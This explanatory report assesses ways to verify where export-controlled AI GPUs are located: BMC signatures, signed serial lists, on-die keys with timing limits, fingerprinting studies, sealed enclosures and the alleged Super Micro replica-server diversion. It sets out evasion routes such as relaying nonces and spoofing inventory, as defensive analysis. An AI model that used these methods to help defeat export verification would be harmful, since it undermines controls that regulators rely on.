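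Motherboards are replaceable too, and ordinary repairs preserve the server's old serial number to keep warranty and inventory records in order. HPE has technicians enter it on the new board, and Dell's servers can restore the old service tag from a backup kept off the motherboard. Because the number is tied to the server's records rather than to a particular motherboard, two boards can end up with the same one.

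An identity key does not transfer in this way. The new board has a new key, or none, and the old board keeps the registered one. If a verifier enrols the new board without withdrawing the original certificate, and the old board still works, the owner has two controllers that can authenticate as the same server. The verifier should therefore withdraw the old certificate before enrolling the new one, and ideally also collect the old board.

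### One controller and eight GPUs

Suppose a register lists controller S, in Kuala Lumpur, as attesting to GPUs 1 to 8. A nearby landmark server sends a nonce and accepts replies that arrive within 5 ms plus an allowance for signing. The verifier could require S's signature alone, a list of GPU serial numbers signed by S, or a signature from each GPU's on-die key.

The owner wants to use the GPUs in Shenzhen and has three ways to arrange it.

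| What the owner does | S's signature alone | Serial numbers signed by S | On-die signatures with a fresh nonce and a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships the GPUs and leaves S in its server | Passes | Fails if S reports what is there. Passes if S gets or gives false numbers | Fails, because no GPU answers |
| Moves S's card to a cheap server without GPUs and ships the old server with a new card | Passes | Same as above | Fails, because no GPU answers |
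| Leaves S in Kuala Lumpur and has it relay requests to the GPUs in Shenzhen | Passes | Passes, with the correct serial numbers | Fails, because the answers arrive at least 25 ms late |

S's signature alone passes every time because S never leaves Kuala Lumpur.

The list of serial numbers works better as long as S reads and reports the numbers correctly. In the first two cases, S would find no GPUs, or different ones, and report a mismatch. But if the owner alters S's firmware, or uses a device on the management bus to report the numbers 1 to 8, S will sign the false list with its genuine key.

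In the relay case, every serial number on the list is correct, because S reads them from the real GPUs, 2,500 km away. The time limit doesn't help, because serial numbers never change. S can store the list once and sign it with each new nonce in a few milliseconds.

If the verifier deals only with the BMC, as in NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, the delay is the only sign it would have that S had forwarded a request to another country.

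The last column depends on that delay. A GPU in Shenzhen can sign a fresh nonce, and its answer would pass if there were no time limit. The journey takes at least 25 ms, so the answer misses the limit, provided that signing takes a predictable time.

If honest GPUs take 20 to 60 ms to sign, the verifier has to allow 60 ms for signing, or 65 ms in total. A GPU in Shenzhen that signs in 20 ms could then answer in 45 ms and pass. A quick reply sent separately from the signature would solve this only if it came from the GPU and not from S.

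On-die signatures also avoid some false alarms. If a technician sent S's card to Shenzhen for repair while all eight GPUs kept working in Kuala Lumpur, a check of S alone would suggest that the server had moved. Or the technician might swap the cards of two neighbouring servers by mistake, so that S detects GPUs 9 to 16. The list would then show eight missing GPUs, although none had left the room. The GPUs' own signatures would give the right result in both cases.

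### The staged replica servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, and that servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

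The group allegedly hid this by placing thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to store the real servers. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly lied to the inspecting officer.

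Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sentencing is due in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

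On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that accuses a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of conspiring with Liaw and Chang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly on behalf of the company Megaspeed and its customers. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain allegations.

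If the replicas were as prosecutors describe, they would have failed all three checks, because a non-working copy has no BMC to sign a nonce, no list to provide and no GPUs to respond. Requesting S's signature would have been enough to expose them, provided that nobody could relay the request.

The servers were supposedly in storage, so the inspector would have had to unpack them and power them up first. A BMC is convenient in this situation because checking the on-die keys probably also requires the host to be running.

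Nobody would have to test thousands of machines. If an inspector picks *n* servers at random and a fraction *f* of them are replicas, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 10% replicas, 22 servers give a 90% chance. If every server is a replica, the first one is enough.

However, a scheme that relied on S's signature would encourage better replicas. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check labels for signs of tampering and to confirm that equipment works. A cheap working server with S's card inside would pass a test of whether it works, and would sign the inspector's nonce with the registered key. It would also pass the serial-number check if it reported false inventory data, but it would have no GPU that could sign as GPU 1.

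### Registering the GPUs' own keys

The most direct way to tie S to its GPUs is to put nine public keys in the register, one for S and one for each GPU, and require a signature for each key. Existing protections for security chips do not create this tie. For example, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) covers protecting the connection between a TPM and the processor whose start-up software it records, such as the host or the BMC, from a device on the wires. The GPUs are not part of that connection.

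Once the GPUs sign for themselves, the verifier needs S's key much less. S can still carry messages, and it can show that the motherboard is present when the host is off. On an H100 with an eRoT, though, a verifier might have to go through the host to reach the on-die key.

The amount of paperwork that repairs create depends on how often GPUs fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 3.5% of eight-GPU servers would have at least one new GPU after a year, compared with 34% at a replacement rate of 5%. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about 450 replacements a year, spread over roughly 440 servers, which is a manageable number of changes to a register. The rate may be different for newer rack systems or companies that run their GPUs harder, but it would have to be many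 times higher before the paperwork became a serious problem.

The removed GPUs are harder to deal with. A failed GPU cannot sign a statement that it has failed, so an owner could report working GPUs as failed and sell them. Collecting or destroying every removed GPU would prevent this. Large false claims would also stand out, since 5,000 reported failures in that fleet would be 11 times the number expected at the normal replacement rate. Replacing the motherboard or S's card would change only one of the nine keys, and the verifier could confirm during the repair that all eight GPUs were still there.

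Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a physical check. A regulator would pick GPUs at random from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Staff there would have to check whether a serial number had been swapped, which they could do conclusively with an on-die signature. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes a few hours, so the deadline leaves time to fly a GPU back. But an owner who had sold the GPUs would first have to get the right one back from the buyer and through customs.

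### Hardware fingerprints

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced physical attacks, and that an attacker might extract an on-die key with tools such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes. They propose identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences in the chip.

Their test starts many processing blocks on the GPU at once and has them race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from one GPU to the next, and the list of results serves as a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, they add up the differences between matching entries:

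distance = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

The verifier also sends a seed, a number that changes which threads race and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint on the same GPU, so an old fingerprint can't be reused. The seed works like a nonce, except that somebody must have recorded the GPU's fingerprint for that seed before the sale.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory.

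| | Tee and Happel | Alpay and Alpay |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs tested | 24, all H200s | 5, all different models |
| Data for the main identification test | 480 runs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU | 358 timing profiles from two GPUs |
| Correct identifications | 98.8% from one run, 100% from the better of two | 100% |
| Longest stability test | Repeated runs only | Six hours at full load on one GPU |

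The two scores of 100% come from different tests. Tee and Happel distinguished GPUs of the same model, which a tracking scheme has to do when an owner swaps one H200 for another. Alpay and Alpay distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. They acknowledge that this does not show that their method can separate two GPUs of one model, and they rely on earlier research for that. In their six-hour run, the timing pattern hardly changed while the GPU was hot and busy.

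Neither sample provides much evidence about a large fleet. With 24 GPUs, the 95% confidence interval for Tee and Happel's better result runs from 98.5% to 100%. An error rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 wrong results each time a verifier checked 100,000 GPUs. Finding the closest match also gets harder as the number of candidates grows.

Timing is a more basic problem. Each of Tee and Happel's runs takes about 2.9 seconds, and they warn that an owner might speed it up, for instance by overclocking the GPU. Cutting the run time by 1% would save 29 ms, more than the 25 ms round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. As published, the method can help show which GPU answered, but it cannot reliably show that the GPU is nearby.

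Alpay and Alpay do measure location, with better results than might be expected from public equipment. They used 168 probes around the world to place a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. But the probes timed an ordinary network reply from the host, not the GPU. They argue that the fingerprint prevents relaying because another GPU would give a different one. This rules out a substitute GPU, but an owner could still leave the host in Kuala Lumpur to answer the probes while the registered GPU produces its fingerprint in Shenzhen.

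Fingerprints would make repairs somewhat slower. Every spare GPU would need a set of recorded answers before anyone installed it. For one check a week over five years, with eight recorded runs per seed as in Tee and Happel's experiment, this takes

260 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 1.7 hours

per GPU. Daily checks would need about 12 hours. A factory could probably fit the shorter session into its existing tests, but a small repair shop would find either one inconvenient.

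Repairs might also cause false alarms. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a power cut or a change in temperature. Moving a GPU to a server with better cooling could conceivably make it look like a different GPU. Replacing S or the motherboard should be less likely to cause a false alarm, because the fingerprint comes from the GPU.

### Sealed enclosures

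An enclosure could physically keep S with its GPUs. Scher and Thiergart discuss a design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor sits beside an AI chip and supervises it. An enclosure around both could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version could be ready in less than two years and that owners could retrofit it to existing chips.

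That design protects a new processor next to the AI chip. Protecting S the same way would require an enclosure around both S and the GPU board that still lets out the heat of eight GPUs. The enclosure would also work against the purpose of a DC-SCM, which is to make the BMC easy to remove. Sealing a new secure processor in with each GPU seems simpler, but then S would no longer be the part that attests to the GPUs' identity.

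Ordinary intrusion detection, which the Open Compute Project's *Project Argus* (2023) specification includes, is much weaker. The sensor usually records only that someone opened the case, which data-centre staff do for every repair. If the record goes through S, the owner may also be able to change it.

Enclosures would affect repairs the most. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, an approved repairer would have to open about 440 units a year in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs sealed in units of eight. This would take about 3,500 GPUs out of service to replace 450. If each repair took 30 days, about 290 GPUs, or 0.3% of the fleet, would be idle at any time. Faults in fans, power supplies or S would add to that number.

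Most operators could probably accept 0.3%. An enclosure that destroys its contents would be harder to accept, because a technician's mistake or a faulty sensor could trigger it. If this happened to one unit in a thousand each year, the same fleet would lose 100 healthy GPUs annually. Erasing S's key instead would cost less. The owner could still remove the GPUs, but S could no longer attest to them, and after a genuine repair the approved repairer could enrol a new key.
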